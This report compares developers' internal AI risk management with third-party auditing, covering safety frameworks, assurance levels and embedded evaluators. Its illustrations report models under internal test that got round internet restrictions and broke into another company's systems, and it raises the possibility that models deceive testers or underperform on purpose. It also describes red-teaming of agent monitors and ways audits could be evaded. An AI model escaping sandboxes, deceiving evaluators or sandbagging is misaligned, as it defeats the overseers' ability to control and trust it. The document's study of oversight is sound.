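# Third-party mitigation of AI risks compared with developers' own risk management

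## What counts as internal and as third-party risk reduction

Developers and third parties can both reduce the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause harm through accidents, deliberate misuse or unintended behaviour. Developers are the organisations that train AI models and decide how people may use them, and they test and restrict their own systems. Third parties are people and organisations outside the developer and not under its control, who can examine those systems, constrain them or guard against them. They include auditors, government testing institutes, regulators, academic researchers, journalists, courts, insurers and the people who maintain software that an AI model might attack.

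How far to rely on developers and on third parties became a practical dispute in 2026. By September, Illinois had a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators the kind of access that the companies' employees have (Charnock, Williams et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). But most outside testing still consisted of sending requests to a model through an external connection before its release.

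### What developers do, and the words for checking it

The most active disagreement is about frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, so the group changes as the technology advances. It also counts companies that significantly extend the abilities of someone else's frontier model, but not those that only build products on one.

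Internal risk management is everything a developer does to control the dangers of its own systems, including testing them, adding safeguards, setting rules for itself and deciding what to release and to whom. Many frontier developers publish part of this as a safety framework, a set of rules for which safeguards a model needs given its capabilities. Under such a framework, a company might hold back a model that could give real help to someone making biological weapons until filters reliably block such help.

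Developers and third parties use the same basic methods of inspection. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system or safeguard to find its weaknesses. An audit examines a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion. How much others can rely on that conclusion depends on the evidence the auditor could obtain. For example, if a model can break into computers, an evaluator counts how many break-in exercises it completes, a red-teamer tries to trick it into helping a thief, and an auditor checks whether the developer runs the monitoring it advertises.

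Few writers distinguish between these terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists red teaming and audits as kinds of evaluation, and Bogen (2025) warns in *Assessing AI* that people who use the words interchangeably expect one exercise to deliver what only another could.

### How an outsider gets in

Scholars also disagree about who counts as a third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls a firm that the developer hires to inspect it an external auditor, and reserves "third-party" for auditors the developer has not hired. *AI auditing* (2024) calls the same firm an internal auditor because it has a contract with the developer, and other scholars call it a second party. The broad definition, anyone outside the developer and not under its control, avoids this dispute, but it covers people in very different positions, who differ mainly in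 how they gain access.

Outsiders invited by a developer work on the developer's terms, under an agreement that sets which version of the model they see, for how long, and what they may publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says its members want outsiders to confirm internal results, run new tests with different methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. It presents this work as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement for them. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, raises the concern that nondisclosure agreements can stop red-teamers from telling the public what they found. In return for accepting such terms, outsiders get access to unreleased models and internal documents that almost no one else can see.

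Regulators and courts can demand records, order changes or impose fines whether or not a developer cooperates, within the limits of the law that empowers them. Those limits can be tight. For example, Cen and Alur note that European data protection authorities have broad authority to test for compliance but must keep to what is necessary and proportionate when they handle personal data.

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups need no permission to study a product that is on sale, and the developer cannot narrow their questions or edit their conclusions. But they usually see only the public version, after its release, and Bogen points out that they may not notice when the developer has changed it.

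Some arrangements mix these positions. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an annual audit, but the developer hires the auditor. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

### Six routes to lower risk

Once in position, outsiders can reduce risk in six ways.

| Route | What the outsider does | Example |
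|---|---|---|
| Finding a hazard | Discovers or measures a danger | A testing institute measures how far a model gets in a simulated attack |
| Verifying a claim | Checks whether a developer's statement is true | An auditor reads activity logs to see whether the promised monitoring takes place |
| Making facts public | Tells customers, voters and legislators what they could not otherwise know | A journalist publishes the results of an internal safety test |
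| Compelling or forbidding | Uses legal authority to order a step or stop one | A government suspends access to a model |
| Pricing risk | Makes danger costly to whoever creates it | An insurer charges more for weak safeguards |
| Protecting those at risk | Makes the likely victims harder to hurt | A software maintainer repairs a flaw before attackers use it |

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. A team that tests a model for dangerous skills generates new facts about its hazards, while a team that reviews a company's risk report verifies claims using facts the company has gathered. The reviewing team may have to publish its verdict without the confidential facts behind it, and readers must then take its word.

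Finding, verifying and publishing all produce knowledge, but knowledge alone does not stop an attack. Red-teaming, in Bogen's words, "is not a mitigation unto itself", because someone at the company still has to retrain the model or add a filter, and someone has to pay for it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) similarly concludes that red teaming needs thresholds set from outside and some form of accountability for the risks it uncovers. According to Brundage and colleagues, safety requires adequate standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them, and an audit supplies only the evidence. Without a standard, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company "thought about safety before deploying this system" without making anyone safer.

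A finding therefore needs a way to reach someone who can act on it. This can require escalation, which means passing an unresolved concern to a person or body with more authority. Charnock and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with a senior employee responsible for safety, then moves to the board of directors or another oversight body, and finally to a government agency.

Orders, prices and protection affect conduct or damage more directly, but they have their own requirements. Regulators need to know what a model can do before they can sensibly forbid anything. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers could base premiums on a company's safety practices and past losses, which would give everyone a measure of the danger. Insurers would need reliable data to do this, and some now exclude AI-related harm altogether. A developer could also pay the premium without changing its behavior.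 Protecting potential victims is the only approach that needs nothing from the developer, so it is the last resort when people who would misuse a model already have it.

### One danger from training to aftermath

Which of these routes are available depends on the stage of a model's life cycle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the life cycle into design and development, testing and deployment, and operation and monitoring, and warns that risks are not neatly confined to one phase. Two more categories help in comparing developers with third parties. The first is internal use, a developer's use of its own models in research and operations, which needs its own category because outsiders see so little of it. The second is the period after an incident, when investigators and courts become involved.

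In computer security, for example, a model that can find vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder can exploit) can help both people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

During training, the developer controls nearly all the measures that can reduce risk. It can filter hacking material out of the training data, teach the model to refuse criminal requests, test saved versions along the way and stop if the results look bad. It can also guard the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, against theft. Outsiders cannot inspect a training run unless the developer lets them or a law gives them the right. Their influence at this stage is indirect. Legislators can oblige a developer to publish its safety framework, and independent researchers can write tests of hacking skill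 for the developer to use.

Developers use a model internally before any customer sees it. Staff use it for coding and experiments, often as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own), so a model that is good at breaking into computers can be running inside the company before release. The developer can confine it to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), limit its permissions and monitor what it does. Charnock and colleagues describe how these controls failed at OpenAI in 2026, when models under internal test got round restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Someone with only a public account could not have examined those controls beforehand, but a developer can invite outsiders to do so. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's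 system for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about.

When releasing a model, the developer chooses who gets access and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had given Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, who used it to search their own software for flaws, and was adding about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements. The company held back general release because, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model.

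Outsiders had several roles at this stage. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the danger. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it thought would take a person 20 hours. The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that one version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. Because versions with the same name can differ this much, there is reason to ask which one a test result describes. The research organisation Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which it could do without anyone's permission.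 Sceptics had based that charge partly on the similar test scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Governments can also restrict access to models, and Anthropic disclosed that the US government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two of its other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Once a model is in operation, its developer can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and tighten filters, but only on its own service. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers, so no single developer could have shut them out. However, the attackers exploited old weaknesses, so potential victims could do a good deal to protect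 themselves, and the agency published advice for them in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

Developers depend most on others for repair. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within about two months, but only each program's maintainers can fix them, and the company now regards checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck. The software industry normally keeps a new flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* commits the company to the same practice. Maintainers have sped up. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes a speech in which Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, counted over a thousand fixes in one month to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

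After an incident, the developer can cut off the model, preserve the logs, fix the weakness and warn the victims. Outsiders can reconstruct what happened, award damages, impose penalties or raise premiums, and the victims can rebuild their defences. What outsiders can do again depends on how they gained access. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A court or regulator with power over the same records could have demanded them, but might have had fewer people able to interpret them.

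### The questions that divide the two approaches

How much to rely on each group's measures depends on five factors. The first is detection, or whether outsiders find dangers that a developer's own staff miss. The second is access, because outsiders who see too little may reach the wrong conclusion, while those who see a great deal may leak secrets or expose a model to theft. The third is independence, or whether someone the developer has chosen or paid can report unwelcome findings. The fourth is effect, or whether developers change their behavior after outsiders report. The fifth is pace, or whether anyone outside a company can check its models as fast as the company changes them.

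## The case for leaving risk management to developers

Unlike outsiders, a developer's staff already have the model, its logs and its training records, and can test a new version on the day it exists. Supporters of developer-led safety argue that these advantages let a company reduce risk faster and more precisely than anyone outside it, if it has a reliable internal process for acting on what its staff find.

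### From capability threshold to release

Frontier developers follow broadly the same sequence, starting with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which their safety frameworks call for more protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four of these thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
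- It can stand in for the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit.
- It has enough autonomy, and enough access to sensitive systems, that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results.
- It can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic would consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of AI progress.

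OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Google DeepMind also uses thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels.

Staff then test models against the thresholds. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the evidence and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model and the riskiest models used internally. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

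Developers decide whether outsiders take part in this testing, and which ones. Anthropic's reports include evaluations conducted "by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI has promised to let government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test its Astra model.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic uses classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers), vets users who are exempt from them, and tightens security around the model's weights. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability. For Critical capability, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

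At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal safety leaders, recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership decides.

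Developers continue monitoring after the decision. OpenAI runs automated monitors on Astra wherever the model works as an agent, including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response that interrupts risky activity. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

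Some laws now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with California and EU rules, but OpenAI (2026) still treats the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Three lines of defence

A process like this can fail without anyone at the top noticing, for example if a team skips a test or nobody reads the alerts. Banks and other large companies guard against this with three "lines of defence". The teams that build and run a product own its risks and operate the controls. Separate functions, such as risk management and compliance, set rules for those teams and check that the rules are followed. Internal audit examines both groups and reports to the board, so the executives it examines cannot simply ignore its findings.

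For example, a research team using a model that is good at breaking into computers would keep it in a sandbox. The security department would set the standard for sandboxes and review alerts. An internal auditor would check whether the alerts reach anyone who can act on them, and tell the board if they do not.

Frontier developers have the beginnings of such a system. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both oversee teams responsible for managing risks. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Outside evaluators were testing particular capabilities and safeguards, and security certificates covered another narrow area. Neither covered much of the risk from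 using powerful models internally before release.

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers create an internal audit function, and they examine four choices a company would face in doing so.

One question is whether to audit the model, the systems around it or the developer's governance. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but that evidence goes out of date quickly as attackers find new tricks, and the work needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. Checking the surrounding systems, such as access controls, logging and incident response, requires more common skills, and the findings stay valid longer. Audits of governance, which examine who can approve a release or override a control, cost the least and stay valid longest. The paper favours combining all three because the safety of dangerous models increasingly depends on the organisation around them, since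 a refusal filter, for instance, cannot stop someone from stealing the weights.

Having employees do the work poses the least risk of leaks, but they may seem less independent than an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need.

The remaining choices are how often to audit and what auditors may see. Annual audits suit the industry poorly because, by the paper's figures, major models appear roughly every 110 days, but constant auditing would burden the teams that do the safety work. The paper recommends different schedules for different subjects and suggests tiered permissions, time limits and secure rooms for sensitive material.

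An internal auditor of this kind could examine a system that outsiders never see and check it again a month later. But the auditor would still work for the company, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge earlier research suggesting that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving, founder-run companies.

Anthropic has other internal checks. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, so many people inside the company could object if the public version were misleading. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must also reach a board member. The company also commissions a roughly annual third-party review, but this covers only whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

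### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

The best argument for relying on developers is that they make the choices that determine how dangerous a model is. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong". He adds that developers may be required to hold a model back. Even then, the developer's own engineers would have to carry out the order.

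Insiders also understand a company's systems and records better than outsiders do. After the Hugging Face break-in, the outside investigators had more material than they could read themselves. An engineer who built the logging system would know which records matter and whom to ask about gaps. The same engineer can often fix a fault immediately, whereas an outsider has to report it to the company and hope that someone gives it priority.

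Developers can also do much of the attacking themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report, and this one had hundreds of participants. Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared its findings with those from bounties that ran from April to September. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October, almost three months early. This is good evidence that a well-equipped developer can match a large group of outsiders on a task that both can attempt. But Anthropic evaluated the results itself, and it needed the outsiders' findings as a benchmark.

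A developer can also pause its own releases. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company did not need a court or regulator to establish a legal basis for the pause, and it could act on a suspicion that might never have met a legal standard of proof.

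Amodei argues that such choices spread. Candidates who choose Anthropic over its rivals because of a safety practice are asked to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". If it works as described, one careful developer can raise standards across the industry without an outside authority. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account of recruitment, which does not show how many rivals changed their safeguards.

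### When developers want outside help

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes when the industry association's members find outside work most useful. They find it useful when a model is near or beyond a capability threshold, where a small error in a test could change the decision, and when a safeguard is of a new type. Outsiders also help in specialised or classified fields, such as some weapons research.

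The forum sees less need for outsiders when a model is far from any threshold, and suggests a targeted check of the developer's own work may then be enough. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power. It also requires nearly the same version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, which outsiders often cannot get. Some techniques are too sensitive to share. Because models do not give the same answer every time, a second result may also differ from the first even if nobody made a mistake.

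A cheaper option is to review the method without rerunning the tests. A reviewer might ask whether a set of hacking exercises measures skill at breaking into systems or only skill at puzzles. OpenAI chose this option when it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to learn what a criminal could do with it. Because repeating that work would have been expensive, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks.

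The forum acknowledges that such a review cannot detect errors that appear only when the test runs, and that repeating tests often reveals these errors, along with biased scoring and results that change with small differences in wording. It also notes that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and that no technical standards exist to make their results comparable.

These are sensible reasons to use outsiders selectively, but developers mostly learn how close a model is to a threshold from their own tests. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will think the model needs little outside checking just when an independent test would be most valuable.

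### The White House accord

The US government endorsed a version of the developer-led approach on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits, which resemble the three lines of defence with an outside auditor added. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed dates for these layers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates and names SpaceX in place of xAI.

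| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed to do by when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
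| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, receive their reports, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The board committee could matter a great deal because, in most of the decisions described above, executives who want to release a product also judge whether it is safe. A committee of directors who do not run the company could hear from the people operating the controls and from the auditors without executives filtering the information. But the accord gives the committee no stated power to block a release, and the companies promised only to "aim" for a first meeting by the end of January.

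Nobody can penalise a company that misses these dates. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one in December and keep its promise without ever receiving a conclusion.

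Trump defended the arrangement by arguing that AI models are hard to inspect. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord does, however, include an outside auditor.

The signatories and the president's advisers disagreed about what the agreement meant. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility for safety. The agreement leaves room for later laws. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that voluntary promises could not reduce the danger, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would.

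### Commercial pressure and self-grading

Pascal's mention of competition points to the main objection to leaving safety to developers. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough lose money and fall behind rivals when they decide it is not.

A New York Times article published on the day of the signing, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), gave a concrete example supporting this objection. It reported that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Independent researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first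 dismissed their reports of flaws that exposed internal messages and code.

The newspaper had seen the emails, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from anonymous employees. Better monitoring also might not have prevented the break-in. The episode is still awkward for the developers' case because the insiders did what that case expects of them. They knew the system, saw the weakness early and told people with the power to fix it, but those people had a release date to meet. An internal auditor reporting to the board would have given the two employees another way to raise the problem, but this would have helped only if the directors were willing to delay the product.

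OpenAI's security problems appear to go back years. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room.

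Self-grading can go wrong less visibly, even at a company that is candid about it. Anthropic (2026) lists four areas in which the company fell short of the first version of its policy. For example, it completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Few companies volunteer such details, and the lapses look minor, but Anthropic itself judged that they posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it defended as a way to avoid rushed work. That may well be right, but a company that merely found the old deadline inconvenient could have made the same change and given the same reason.

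Competition has also changed what Anthropic promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. The rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to meeting the stricter industry-wide standard by itself. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

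The logic is hard to fault from a single company's point of view, but it also means that a developer's restraint depends partly on what its competitors do, which no internal process can control.

OpenAI told The New York Times that it takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts promptly on flaws that outside researchers report. It acknowledged that it needed to improve faster. The company also paused training of its most advanced model and cancelled the release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra. Together with Anthropic's pause in November, these decisions show that developers can give up revenue for safety without being ordered to. But OpenAI made its decisions after its models had attacked other organisations, so they are better evidence that a developer can respond to a disaster than that it will act on a warning.

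Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom and thinks the Race to the Top can counteract it. But he does not want to rely on the Race to the Top alone, and in his November essay he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits. Anthropic goes further in its policy, concluding that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

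## The case for independent auditors with access to confidential information

Nobody can judge a developer's safety argument without seeing the evidence for it, and developers keep much of that evidence secret. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts examine the confidential records, as auditors already do with companies' accounts, and publish a conclusion that customers, investors and governments could rely on.

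### Why publishing more is not enough

Brundage and colleagues say that developers could publish more about safety than they do, but argue that some facts should stay private. Requiring developers to publish everything relevant to safety would be a simpler remedy, but a full account of how a filter recognises questions about biological weapons would help people get past it, and a full account of how a company trains its models would help its competitors.

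Interpreting published facts also takes expertise. Suppose a company reports that its new model failed nearly all of a set of hacking exercises. The result is reassuring only if the model had enough attempts and suitable tools, and if the company did not leave out a worse result from another test. Public reports rarely contain enough detail to check this, and most readers would not know what to look for even if the detail were there.

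Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to become more important. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Because criminals and governments already misuse AI, developers have a reason to publish less about their safeguards. Models may also learn to deceive their testers or deliberately underperform, which would be hard to notice from the final answers alone.

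When the public cannot see the evidence, it has reason to doubt a developer's claims, because the developer has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues add that people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves. An auditor who works with several companies can bring a fresh view and compare their practices.

Readers must still trust the auditor, so an audit helps them only if the auditor is more independent than the developer and has seen enough information to reach correct conclusions.

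### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, where a finding about one part is treated as if it described the whole. A developer's best-known product may be well guarded while an internal version of the same model has fewer restrictions and more access. A model that was safe when the auditor tested it may become dangerous when the company connects it to a new tool or loosens a filter.

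Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If a company cannot account for some of its computing, it may have trained or run a model that it did not disclose.

Even with this wider view, people can confuse three jobs: testing what a model can do, checking whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework, and, most broadly, weighing all the evidence about how much risk the company creates. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, call the second job a compliance review and distinguish it from asking whether the framework is good enough.

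Suppose a developer's framework requires hacking tests only before public release, and its staff have been using a model much more capable than the released one internally for months. An evaluator could correctly find that the released model is poor at hacking, and a compliance reviewer could confirm that the company ran every test it had promised. Someone assessing the company's overall risk might still be alarmed by the internal model.

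Compliance reviews vary in depth. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the four largest accounting firms reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. In the most demanding version, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and inspect code and monitoring systems. They break the framework into specific controls and check each one every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

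Such reviews could improve behaviour as well as measure it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems that senior managers have not heard about from them. Reviews might also ease competitive pressure. Some developers decide how much risk is acceptable partly by what their rivals release, so they have more reason to keep a safeguard if they know a rival is keeping its own. But a compliance review checks a company against its own commitments, so a company can pass by promising very little.

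METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example of the broader job. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR read the argument alongside unpublished Anthropic material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR was assessing whether the evidence justified the company's confidence, which neither a hacking test nor a compliance review would have shown.

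### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Accountants already distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors have access to more information and rely less on claims they haven't verified.

For example, suppose a developer claims, "We monitor every AI agent we run inside the company, and our staff promptly review every serious alert."

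For **limited assurance (AAL-1)**, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. It can send requests to several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning and switch some safety filters on and off. The company also provides an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart and written statements about its practices. The team interviews a few important employees. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or glaring contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor must largely trust what the company says, and would probably miss a model that nobody mentioned.

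This auditor could say that the company has described a monitoring system for agents that use this model, and that the audit found no obvious contradiction in the company's documents. The auditor could not say whether the system works as described or whether it covers agents that use other models.

In a moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2), the auditor spends months at the company and relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets partial access to the inner workings of important systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. It also repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness, selective reporting of favourable results, and differences between policy and practice. The auditor still has to assume that its samples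 are typical and that the company is not deliberately deceiving it.

Such an auditor could check the monitoring claim and report that, in the sampled logs, the monitors covered the agents they were supposed to cover and staff reviewed the serious alerts promptly. An agent that ran outside the sampled systems could still have escaped notice.

At the high assurance level (AAL-3), a lead auditor stays for several years and brings in specialists as needed. The auditor has full access to all models, continuous access to internal messages about safety, and the authority to examine any system or decision. It watches major training runs and releases as they happen, and its approval lapses when something important changes. Auditors at this level should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, provided their monitoring tools work properly and at least one auditor is honest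 and competent.

An auditor with access to confidential information could compare the agents' logs with records of the company's total computing use. It could then report that, over the past year, it found no significant agent activity that the monitors missed, and that it followed serious alerts from detection to review. A company that had tampered with the tools for recording computing use might still fool the auditor.

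At the **very high assurance level (AAL-4)**, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams have access to the whole organisation and can inspect its buildings at short notice. Chips confirm cryptographically what they are running, logs reveal any attempt to alter them, and employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Even then, someone might find an unforeseen way to evade the audit.

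The auditors could now say: "The company monitors all its agents, and we would have detected a serious attempt to hide one."

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate what each level would cost and when it might be possible. They describe the cost figures as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
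| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, given standard methods and better protection for trade secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if large investments began soon |

They recommend limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest "most advanced" might mean any company that, in the previous year, produced a system within three months of the best available.

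Audits at the two achievable levels are therefore better at catching mistakes than deliberate deception, and a company that set out to deceive its auditor could probably pass at either level. An auditor's report should state the level of the audit so that readers don't mistake three weeks of testing for a thorough investigation.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

Most of the evidence needed for the higher levels exists only inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and testing the model alone cannot examine those. Apollo Research has an interest in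 this conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, since the break-in happened during internal testing.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues identify seven choices that a developer and its evaluators need to make, and recommend a starting point for each.

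| Choice | Main options | Recommended starting point |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any internal system or practice that affects risk | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and model alignment |
| How to gather information | Systems, staff and documents | All of these, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
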